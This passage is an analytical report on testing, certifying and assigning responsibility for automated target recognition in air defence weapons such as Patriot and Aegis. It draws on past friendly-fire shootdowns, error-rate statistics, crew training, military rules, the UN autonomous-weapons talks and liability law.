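When a supervisor has time to step in, testers can save effort by measuring the machine and the supervisor separately. If the machine tries to engage at most one friendly flight in 45,000, and the supervisor stops at least nine in ten of those attempts, then at most one friendly flight in 450,000 is wrongly engaged. Showing the first with 95 percent confidence takes 135,000 friendly flights in which the machine never tries to engage. Showing the second with the same confidence takes 29 attempted wrong engagements, all stopped by supervisors. The combined claim has about 90 percent confidence.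 But the 29 have to be mistakes that the machine really makes, and supervisors who expect errors in a test will probably catch more than supervisors three months into a quiet deployment.

### Which trials count

The 3/*n* bound applies only to flights like those in the test. Suppose all 1.35 million test aircraft had working transponders and the weapon engaged none of them, but 2 percent of friendly aircraft in a war are silent. If the weapon fires at one silent friendly aircraft in 100, it will wrongly engage one friendly flight in 5,000, which is 90 times the limit.

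Engineers can use the same arithmetic to make a test smaller. If they can show from the code that the weapon never fires at a track with a valid encrypted reply, they only need to test friendly aircraft that don't reply, and 27,000 flights without an error are enough. They must check separately that the software attaches replies to the right tracks. The result also depends on the assumption that 2 percent of friendly aircraft are silent. If jamming or an expired key silenced 20 percent, the same 27,000 flights would support a claim ten times weaker, one error in 45,000.

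Trials provide less evidence when they are too similar. Testers could produce 1.35 million flights by replaying 1,350 recorded ones 1,000 times each, with small changes in speed and height. If the weapon gives the same answer for every version of a flight, the testers effectively have only 1,350 trials and can claim an error rate no better than one in 450.

Simulation can produce more flights than other test methods, and it can include situations too dangerous to stage with live missiles. But it contains only what its programmers thought to include, so it is better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. If interference between radars caused the false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, a simulator that modelled one Patriot battery at a time could have run for years without producing that track. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has cautioned UN negotiators about relying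 on "realistic simulations" for testing.

Developers can also connect the software to a working radar with no weapon attached and record each time the software would have fired. Ten radars that each detect 1,000 flights a day would record 1.35 million flights in 135 days. Most of these would be airliners with working transponders, flying straight in peacetime. Developers can replay the recordings whenever they change the software, but the recordings won't contain replies to any extra IFF queries the new version sends.

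Exercises add real crews, jamming, worn equipment and pilots who return by the wrong route, but they produce few trials. If 40 crews each judge 50 friendly tracks without a mistake, the 2,000 results support a claim of at most about one error in 670. A buyer therefore has to combine all three methods, and should ask the supplier to report each method's results separately so that a million simulated flights do not hide three mistakes in an exercise.

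### Crews and surprises in a later Patriot test

The Army's test of Post-Deployment Build 6, the Patriot software upgrade that followed the 2003 shootdowns, had weaknesses that more trials would not have fixed. Hawley observed the test unit's training from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews were not performing at the required level. The training also gave too little attention to air battles, which were the main subject of the test.

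When test crews cannot cope, planners often restrict or script events so that the test can continue. Hawley saw this often during the Patriot test. He uses the US government audit agency's term "hollow test" for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but teaches people little about the system. Scripting removes the events most likely to expose a fault. The crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 had passed drills but failed in situations the drills had not covered.

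Friendly-fire shootdowns, dropped tracks and lost network connections still occurred in the test, but nobody could tell how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from poorly trained crews. Hawley argues that testers must first confirm that crews have the skills needed for the test.

Conversely, a specially prepared crew can make a system look safer than it will be with the crews who get it. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgrade required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. A fairer test would use two groups of crews, one with the training every crew will receive and one with the training the system requires. If only the second group performs safely, the buyer has to pay for that training or reject the system.

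The testers also treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the weapon's, and thought questionnaires could cover most of it. Hawley objects that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". A crew may report that the display is clear because they don't know what it leaves out. It would be better to have a separate team insert unannounced faults, such as a dead transponder or a second radar that creates false tracks, and count what the crew shoots at.

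After the test, Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software, with a promise to fix the problems later. Army rules required the programme manager to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults, and the independent evaluator tracked its progress but had no power to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. The release request did little to address the problems with training and crew performance. Each kind of finding in a test report therefore needs a named person who must act on it, and someone must have the authority to withhold the weapon until they do.

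### From test results to permitted conditions

A buyer without 1.35 million clean flights may still be able to field the weapon, by limiting how many friendly aircraft it meets. After *n* clean test flights, the upper bound on the expected number of wrong engagements in service is:

friendly flights met in service × 3/*n*

The one-in-450,000 limit came from allowing 0.09 wrong engagements in a war. To stay within that allowance, the number of friendly flights the weapon encounters in service must be no more than 3 percent of the number it encountered in testing. A test of 135,000 friendly flights without a wrong engagement would therefore permit about 4,000 friendly flights in service. Commanders could reach that total in three days over a busy front, or spread it over a year at a remote base.

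This works only if flights in service resemble those in the test, so the permission must also state the conditions it covers. The table gives an invented example for a battery that may fire automatically at missiles.

| What the permission covers | Example | What suspends automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One sector north of the battery, out to 60 km | The battery moves, or its radar fails an alignment check |
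| Duration | 30 minutes at a time | The time runs out without a renewal |
| Target class | Ballistic missiles that a second kind of sensor confirms | The second sensor fails |
| Friendly and civilian traffic | No airliners, and at most 20 friendly flights a day | An airliner enters, or the daily limit is reached |
| Identity sources | IFF and data link both pass their self-checks | Either one fails |
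| Tested conditions | Desert, no more than two other Patriot radars nearby, current software | Any of these changes |

The last row matters most for recognisers that learn from images, because their accuracy can fall sharply on new terrain. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the image-recognition software in Maven, which was trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When American staff tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. A permission limited to the tested terrain would have ruled out that use from the start.

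The target class should also be one that the sensors can identify. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting others to objects that are military by nature. That would allow attacks on a tank but not on a petrol station, which becomes a lawful target only through its use. The restriction would protect civilians well but do less for friendly forces, whose tanks are also military by nature.

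Suspending automatic fire should normally return the weapon to firing only with human approval, because switching it off completely could leave a base undefended. The crew should be able to suspend automatic fire at once, but a commander outside the battery should decide when to restore it, since the people under attack have the strongest reason to dismiss a warning.

Forces also need a fleet-wide threshold for suspending automatic fire. Wrong "hostile" labels are far more common than wrong engagements, so counting them reveals a bad system sooner. Suppose permission for automatic fire was based on an assumed rate of one wrong label per 10,000 friendly flights. At that rate, four or more wrong labels in 10,000 flights would occur by chance only about one time in 50, so four is a reasonable threshold for suspending automatic fire and investigating. The count depends on crews reporting wrong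 labels even when they do no harm, and Patriot units failed to report the anomalies they saw in 2003.

### What the rules in force require

None of the main American, British or international rules sets a maximum error rate. The table compares the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, and the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). The last is a draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), written by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

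| Rule | Testing | Human judgement | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after changes | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | How many trials, and which level is appropriate |
| Article 36 (1977) | None named; the state must determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful | Not mentioned | What evidence is enough, who reviews it and who sees the result |
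| British policy (2022) | Reliability is one of five principles | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | How reliable a weapon must be, and how much involvement a context needs |
| UN draft (December 2025, not binding) | Tests that let users understand what the weapon can and cannot do | "Context-appropriate" judgement and control throughout the weapon's life | Acceptable error rates and the amount of testing |

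The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation treated the 2023 version as current policy in April 2026. It requires weapons to complete engagements within the area and time the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request further input from an operator. These limits are close to the permitted conditions described above. The directive does not connect the limits to test evidence, so a commander can choose an area far busier than any used in testing.

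Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Patriot at a fixed base and Aegis aboard a ship seem to qualify. The exemption makes sense for weapons that must act in seconds, but it leaves the systems with the best-documented mistakes outside the strictest review.

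A June 2026 draft bill in the U.S. Senate would put some of this into law. The Defense Secretary would have to categorise autonomous weapons, with some exemptions, by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to personnel and civilians. Operators would have to keep a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways, which would help after a first mistake but do little to prevent it.

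Article 36 applies to states that have ratified Additional Protocol I. The United States has not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask whether the weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". A recogniser that is lawful over open sea may be unlawful near a city, so in a useful review, the reviewers would specify where the weapon may operate and give those limits to commanders.

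A weapon that is dangerous to its own side can also pass a legal review, because the law of war protects civilians but mostly does not protect soldiers from their own army's mistakes. A recogniser that often mistook friendly jets for missiles might pass an Article 36 review and still be unfit to buy, so the buyer needs a separate safety standard for friendly fire.

Britain's other four principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, and the reduction of bias and harm. They give officials good questions to ask a supplier but no threshold for rejecting a weapon. Britain is also spending more than £1 billion on a "Digital Targeting Web" to speed up targeting decisions. Faster decisions may leave less time for the human involvement Britain promises.

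China took a narrower position in a 2022 paper for the UN talks, which described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features, including lethality, the absence of human intervention throughout an attack, and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it starts. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one with an off switch would not be banned, no matter how often it selected the wrong target.

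### The UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United Nations (2025) reports that from 2024 the convention's group of experts had a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

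The drafts became less specific about testing. An earlier version called for states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the removal of this wording. "Adequately" is vague, but "reliable" would have given a reviewer a reason to ask for an error rate.

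Campaigners also disputed which changes to a weapon should lead to a new legal review. The December 2025 draft covered modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant". The objection is stronger for trained networks than for older software, because a developer may have to rerun the whole test set to find out whether retraining has had a significant effect. A full legal review of every small update would be excessive, but rerunning the tests automatically could show which updates need one.

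The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers these weapons. Most governments at the conference held that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting.

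*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with majority support. By about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

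The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue one outside this convention. Governments agreed treaties that way on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither. For at least the next two years, anyone buying a recogniser will have to set its error rate and test standards without help from this convention.

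### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A supplier would have to meet standards for robustness, verification, human oversight, explainability and privacy. It would also have to provide a "model card", a document that lists the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system has passed its tests, its known failures, and the uses for which it should not be fielded.

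The list of excluded uses is the best part of this proposal. If a card had listed Patriot's known misclassification of tracks, someone might have had to decide whether crews should rely on the label "anti-radiation missile". But the proposal sets no error rate or number of trials, and a card can list a fault without its frequency. Buyers should require the number of trials, the number of errors and the upper bound on the error rate for each set of conditions.

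The group also proposes at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. It cites research, including a study of drivers, to argue that people gain almost no awareness of a situation in less than three seconds and little more after seven. But it would exempt defensive systems that must respond faster, probably including Patriot, its main example of failed supervision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had more than five seconds anyway, but they lacked a reason to doubt the label.

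The main objection to certification is that it would delay weapons that troops need. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adoption at "wartime speed", and there can be good reasons for speed. Suppose a new interceptor would save ten lives a month, and certification takes six months. The delay would lead to 60 deaths. If the tests have a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise destroy an airliner with 150 people aboard, they would save 15 lives on average. The delay would be justified only if the chance of such a fault were above 40 percent, or if the force could meanwhile use the interceptor where there are no airliners.

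Certification could also come too early if the Pentagon required it before awarding a contract. *Machine Failing* criticised the Pentagon for fixing requirements before users could try the software, and certifying a system based on a supplier's prototype would repeat that mistake. Small companies might not be able to pay for large trials without a contract. The Pentagon could instead award a contract for development and testing, then require certification before anyone connects the software to a live weapon.

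The objection is weaker as a case for finishing testing after fielding. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are already adopting AI faster than they can test it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. With too few testers, systems wait longer for certification, so some of the delay that critics fear would come from staffing decisions.

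*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues for rigorous testing rather than an outright ban on AI in weapons, though it describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for them. Testing need not delay every use equally. A force could first allow automatic fire in a closed sector with almost no friendly traffic, while running the same software over busier areas with its launchers disconnected. Each month of clean results would permit slightly wider use. The force could test an urgent software update on the recorded flights overnight, then limit automatic fire to the closed sector until crews had tried the update in an exercise.

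## Investigating a wrong engagement and assigning responsibility

Even a well-tested weapon with tight limits on where it may fire will occasionally hit the wrong aircraft. Responses to past mistakes have ranged from murder convictions to no reprimands at all.

| Case | Who investigated | Discipline or prosecution | Payments to victims | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | US Central Command | None | $61.8 million to Iranian families | Fogarty recommended changes to displays and training |
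| Black Hawks, 1994 | US Air Force | One court-martial, ending in acquittal; later flying bans | $100,000 for each foreign victim | Closer coordination of helicopters and fighters |
| Tornado, 2003 | US Central Command; Royal Air Force | None | No special payment known | Patriot training and procedures |
| F/A-18, 2003 | US Central Command; US Army | An Army board recommended one reprimand | No special payment known | Patriot training and procedures |
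| Flight MH17, 2014 | Dutch-led international team | Three murder convictions in absentia | A Dutch court ordered about €16 million | None known |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Iran | Ten convictions | Iran offered $150,000 per victim | None known |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | US Navy | Undisclosed | Nobody died | Aegis software and 15 training initiatives |

The table leaves out the 2026 losses because their causes are still unsettled. Cunningham (2026) reports in *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz* that a full investigation of the December F-16 loss is under way.

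### What the authorities paid, punished and published

The Pentagon released Fogarty's report on the *Vincennes*, with deletions, less than seven weeks after the shootdown. General Crist wanted a letter of censure for the air defence adviser who had passed on the reports of a descent without checking them, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against it. The Navy later gave Captain Rogers a medal for his time in command.

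The families waited much longer. Iran first asked the UN's aviation agency to condemn the shootdown and then, unhappy with its response, sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. The United States objected to the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before the judges had ruled on the objection.

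The Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded a payment of $131.8 million for several disputes between the two countries, including $61.8 million for the airliner case. Families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. According to Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, the State Department said that no American money would go to Iran's government. The United States expressed regret but did not accept legal liability.

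After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force charged the F-15 wingman with 26 counts of negligent homicide and five AWACS officers with dereliction of duty. It gave the lead pilot immunity in return for his testimony. It then dropped every charge except those against one AWACS officer, and a court-martial acquitted him in 1995. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, thought it had been too lenient, and barred both pilots and several AWACS officers from flying duties for three years.

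The American Forces Press Service reported that no American was charged or disciplined over the Tornado shootdown. It is unclear whether the tactical director in the F/A-18 case received the reprimand that the Army's board recommended.

The Navy blamed the captain of the *Gettysburg* for deciding to fire, but it did not name him in its report or publish any penalty. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes a senior official as saying that measures ranged from taking away a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law. The official added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

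This left people unsure what had happened to Captain Hodges. Some articles said the Navy had "relieved" him, which can mean that it fired him, but the Navy also uses the word whenever one captain hands over to another. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that he finished his tour and left after a ceremony at sea on 30 January 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) calls it a standard two-year tour.

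The U.S. Navy has been more open about other accidents. About a week after the carrier *Harry S. Truman* hit a merchant ship in February 2025, the Navy announced that it had removed the ship's captain. After a fire wrecked the assault ship *Bonhomme Richard* in 2020, the Navy named the former captain and executive officer and disclosed that each had received a punitive letter of reprimand and lost pay.

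### Whether blame reached the people who could have prevented the error

The person best placed to prevent an error is usually someone who knows about the fault and has the authority and time to correct it. A crew with a minute to decide seldom meets all three conditions.

The Tornado's crew died partly because somebody accepted criteria that classified a descending jet as a missile. Clearing the Patriot crew was fair, but Central Command's public finding cited only the aircraft's transponder and named nobody responsible for the criteria. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board recommended punishing the person who gave the last order. He could have prevented the launch, but so could whoever approved a procedure in which readying a launcher fired a missile.

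The people charged in the Black Hawk case were also those closest to the event. It was reasonable to investigate the pilots, because they had time to look again. But many units had known for months that helicopters entered the zone before the fighters' sweep, and only more senior officers could have made everyone follow one schedule. Those officers faced administrative measures at most.

Rogers is the clearest case of someone who could have prevented the error but was not punished. He took his ship into Iranian waters against standing orders and put a less experienced officer at the air defence console. He made both decisions before the seven minutes in which his crew misread the airliner, so combat stress is a weaker excuse for those decisions than for the misreading.

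The captain of the *Gettysburg* could have asked more questions before firing, but he could not repair a fleet-wide software fault or give his ship more time with the strike group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, as writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from poor equipment and limited practice. Senior officers rarely admit fault this directly. The Navy did not disclose the penalties, so it is unknown whether he faced any consequences.

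Iran's prosecutions followed a similar pattern. In 2023 a military court sentenced the commander of the missile battery that shot down Flight 752 to 13 years, and nine others to between one and three years. The victims' families objected that the court had spared the senior officials who kept the airspace open.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they cannot predict every choice of a machine that learns. The commander decided to use the weapon but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical, because he thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can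 be held responsible for each killing.

The usual reply is that the commander and the state remain responsible. A commander who orders an artillery barrage does not choose where each shell lands, but he is still responsible for firing it near a village. In 2019 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap depends on errors that nobody could have foreseen or controlled. The Tornado shootdown doesn't meet that condition, because Patriot's testers had already seen the system misclassify tracks and people had decided to field it with that fault. The crew followed the rules and nobody was punished, but the Army could have held the people who made that decision responsible if it had recorded who they were.

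The ghost track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown is closer to what Sparrow had in mind, because it came from an unexpected interaction between radars. Trained recognisers will produce more unexpected errors. A developer may be unable to predict which image a network will misidentify, but testers can still estimate the network's error rate, and a named official can take responsibility for accepting it.

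Suppose an official accepts an expected 0.09 wrong engagements in a war, the strict limit worked out for the Patriots of 2003. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9 percent, so a single mistake might be bad luck. The chance of two or more is about one in 260. After two, investigators should suspect that the tests were poor, that commanders used the weapon outside the tested conditions, or that the errors shared a cause.

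If the official set a defensible limit and everyone kept to it, a wrong engagement could still occur without anyone having done wrong. The reply to Sparrow does not fully answer this case. Being responsible for accepting a risk is different from being to blame for a particular death, and a bereaved family may reasonably want more than a statistic. But surgery and aviation also cause deaths for which no one is to blame, and most people do not conclude that operating or flying is unethical. The comparison is imperfect because patients and passengers benefit from the operation or flight that puts them at risk, while an airline passenger gains nothing from a nearby missile battery. This difference is a strong reason for the state to pay compensation whether or not anyone was at fault.

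### Elish's moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, worries that a person may get the blame for something they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

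The tactical director in the F/A-18 case fits her description well. He gave an order to prepare, but the automatic mode turned it into a launch, and the board then faulted him for not aborting the missile.

The *Gettysburg*'s captain is a weaker example of a crumple zone, because investigators thought he could have reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. The Navy's public summary did more to create one than the investigation did, by omitting the IFF fault.

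In the *Vincennes* case, the roles were almost reversed, because the computers had the right data, the crew misreported it, and the crew's superiors protected them. Elish's idea is therefore a useful warning about who may be blamed, but it can't show that an operator was blameless. Investigators still have to ask what the operator could see, how much time was available and what the operator had been trained to do.

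Buyers can create a crumple zone when they write the requirements. If a contract makes the operator responsible for vetoing wrong shots but the operator has four seconds to check each one, the operator will take the blame for mistakes nobody could have caught. A force should hold an operator responsible for a veto only if ordinary crews have shown they can use it in the time available.

### What each kind of liability requires

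Much of the disagreement about responsibility comes from treating different legal questions as one.

| Kind of liability | Who answers | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A person | A criminal act and the state of mind the offence requires, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Command discipline | A member of the force | Neglect of a duty that the person knew or should have known about; a superior can remove a captain merely for losing confidence in them |
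| State responsibility | A state | That the act was the state's and broke an international obligation |
| Manufacturer liability | A company | That a defect caused the harm, and that no legal protection for military contractors applies |
| Compensation without fault | A state or a fund | That the weapon caused the harm and the claimant qualifies |

An honest mistake about a target is rarely a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers *intentionally* directing an attack against civilians, and a crew that believes it is firing at an F-14 does not intend to attack civilians. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt, which could cover a commander who knew a recogniser often misidentified airliners as bombers and used it anyway. Command responsibility is of limited help because it concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates'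 crimes, and software cannot commit a crime.

Dutch judges convicted three men of murder over Flight MH17 in 2022, although they accepted that the missile had probably been meant for a military aircraft. The men were not lawful combatants, so in the judges' view they had no right to shoot down any aircraft. A regular soldier who made the same mistake would have had a much better defence.

Discipline is easier to impose when someone has disregarded a specific instruction, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not done. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers on a training range in Afghanistan after a controller had told him to hold fire, and killed four. The Air Force first charged him with manslaughter but eventually punished him for dereliction of duty without a court-martial, giving him a published reprimand and a fine of about $5,700.

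A state can be responsible for a wrong engagement even if no individual is found guilty, because Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do. A claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule, for example by failing to take feasible precautions, and find a court that can hear the case. Iran never got a ruling on Flight 655. In 2025, 11 years after the crash of MH17, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible, but Russia had already left the court's system. NATO allies have even less chance of a ruling against each other, because a 1951 agreement waives many claims between them for the deaths of service members on duty.

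### Suing the makers of a weapon

Relatives of some of those killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dismissed both claims. The judges held that courts could review such a case, but that Congress had not agreed to let people sue the government over combat in time of war. The claim against the government therefore failed whether or not the crew had been negligent.

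The court gave three reasons for this immunity. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. War has countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate only those hurt through negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for acts meant to protect their own lives. The court extended the immunity to the manufacturers, reasoning that they owed no duty of care to people against whom the Navy directed force.

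The first reason is much weaker for manufacturers. An engineer who designs an IFF readout in peacetime is not making a life-or-death decision under fire, and more caution in the design could have saved 290 people. The second reason supports compensating more victims of war rather than none.

Friendly forces face other legal barriers. The Feres doctrine bars American service members from suing their government for injuries that arise from their service, as the New York Law Journal's *Military Contractors Claim Mantle of Government to Defend Tort Suits* (2015) explains. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), families of Marines killed by an American Maverick missile sued its maker instead, claiming that a manufacturing defect had sent the missile off course. The court dismissed the suit, partly because a trial would have had to examine battlefield decisions and secret information about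 the missile.

The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* gives suppliers a more general defence. It protects a company from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of any danger that it knew about and the government did not.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court limited contractors' protection from negligence suits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case about a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber whom a contractor employed in Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), contractors are now protected only when their conduct can be considered the government's own. A contractor that disobeyed its instructions can be sued. The ruling's effect on *Koohi* is uncertain because the case concerned supervision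 of workers, not weapon design, but *Koohi*'s protection of the Aegis manufacturers looks more open to challenge.

For Patriot, these rules would probably still protect the manufacturer, because the Army's own tests had revealed the misclassifications and the Army accepted the system. *Boyle* is harder to apply to a trained recogniser, because the government may specify an accuracy and leave the company to choose the training data. A lawyer could then argue that a gap in those data was the company's decision. A supplier that knew its network failed on snow and did not tell the buyer would be in an even weaker position, so written lists of known faults protect honest suppliers as well as crews.

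Very few victims are likely to win such a case, so payment without proof of fault matters more to them. The American military already pays a fixed sum when a service member dies on duty, whatever the cause. A similar scheme for people outside the military could pay within months, once investigators confirmed whose weapon had hit them. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the US government paid $100,000 to the family of each of the 11 foreigners killed but made no such payment to the families of the 15 Americans. A scheme should set its amounts in advance, and families should not have to give up their right to see the investigation's findings in order to accept the money.

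### Named owners

The force should name one person for each of three jobs before it fields a recogniser:

- **The threshold:** this person sets how certain the system must be before it fires on each mission, and records the harms and base rate assumed.
- **The known-fault list:** this person collects faults from suppliers, testers and crews, and tells everyone who uses the system.
- **The decision to field:** this person accepts the remaining risk and signs the conditions in which the weapon may fire automatically.

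Britain did something similar after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found serious failures in how the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had judged the aircraft's safety. The ministry then created a military aviation regulator and made named senior "duty holders" personally responsible for risks to life.

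Military officers change jobs every two or three years, so a name on a form can soon be out of date. Each successor should have to sign for the open faults on taking over, and investigators should be able to see who held the job on any date. The owner of the fault list also needs the power to get faults repaired. If a superior refuses the owner's request for money to repair an IFF fault, the record should show the refusal and the superior's name. Otherwise the owner becomes another, higher-ranking crumple zone, blamed for a fault they had no power to fix.

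### Records an investigator needs

The *Vincennes* tapes let investigators check the crew's memories, but left out what the captain and his advisers had seen on their own displays. A modern system should save:

- sensor data from before the software processed them, with IFF queries and replies
- every track, label and score, including labels that later changed
- the software version, threshold and mode settings in use
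- what each display showed, and each button press
- voice circuits and data-link messages, all timed by one clock

Storage is not a serious obstacle. A recording at ten megabits per second takes up 4.5 gigabytes an hour, or about 3.2 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Raw radar data can be far larger, so a battery might keep only the last few hours of it. After an abort, a cease-fire call or a reported wrong label, the system should automatically stop overwriting data, and a copy should go to somebody outside the unit.

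Investigators who have the original inputs and software can rerun the engagement. If the recogniser makes the same mistake, they can change one input at a time to find the cause. If it does not, the cause may lie in timing or a sensor.

An attack drone usually destroys its records when it explodes. It could send its last image, score and software version over its data link before impact, but jamming may prevent that. Ukrainian investigators recovered readable software from the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, so a small protected memory might also survive. The data would need strong encryption, because the enemy will often reach the wreckage first.

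### Who investigates and what they publish

The force that had fired conducted most of these inquiries. Fogarty worked for the command responsible for the *Vincennes*. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the *Gettysburg* investigation, commanded a different carrier strike group, which gave him some independence. But Wikoff, whose own decisions were among the causes of the incident, approved his findings.

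The Tornado case suggests that a second investigator can broaden the inquiry. Central Command had blamed the transponder, but the British board, whose own service had lost two airmen, looked well beyond it. An investigator from the victims' side can be biased too, but this board also criticised British procedures.

Investigations of missed threats have the same credibility problem. The Army assigned no blame in its report on an Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and said that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. Radar had not detected the drone. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026).

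The lead investigator should report to someone outside the operational chain of command, such as an inspector general, and have the right to demand logs from the force and software from the supplier. Serving operators and engineers should join the team, since outsiders may not know what a normal track looks like. If the victims are foreign, their government should be able to appoint a member.

International civil aviation rules offer reasonable deadlines, with a preliminary report due within 30 days of an accident and a final report within a year if possible.

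| Time after the engagement | What has to happen | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Preserve the logs | The commander of the unit |
| 24 hours | Warn every unit with the same software and suspend automatic fire in similar conditions | The owner of the fielding decision |
| 30 days | Publish the basic facts and any fault already confirmed as fixed | The investigator |
| 12 months | Publish the causes, and name an owner and a date for each repair | The investigator |
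| The date set for each repair | Show that the repair works, or withdraw permission for automatic fire in the affected conditions | The owner of the fielding decision |

The other deadlines are much less useful without the last one. Corrections to Aegis were still under way a year after the *Gettysburg* fired, and testers saw Patriot fratricides again in 2005 and 2006. A commander could still ask for an exception during a war, but would have to accept the risk in writing.

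Investigators should withhold detection ranges, exact thresholds and unfixed faults from the public report. An enemy who knew which flight paths a system ignores could send missiles along them, and one who knew that IFF was failing could try to provoke more friendly fire. Allies whose aircraft are at risk still need these details, which investigators should give them in a classified annex.

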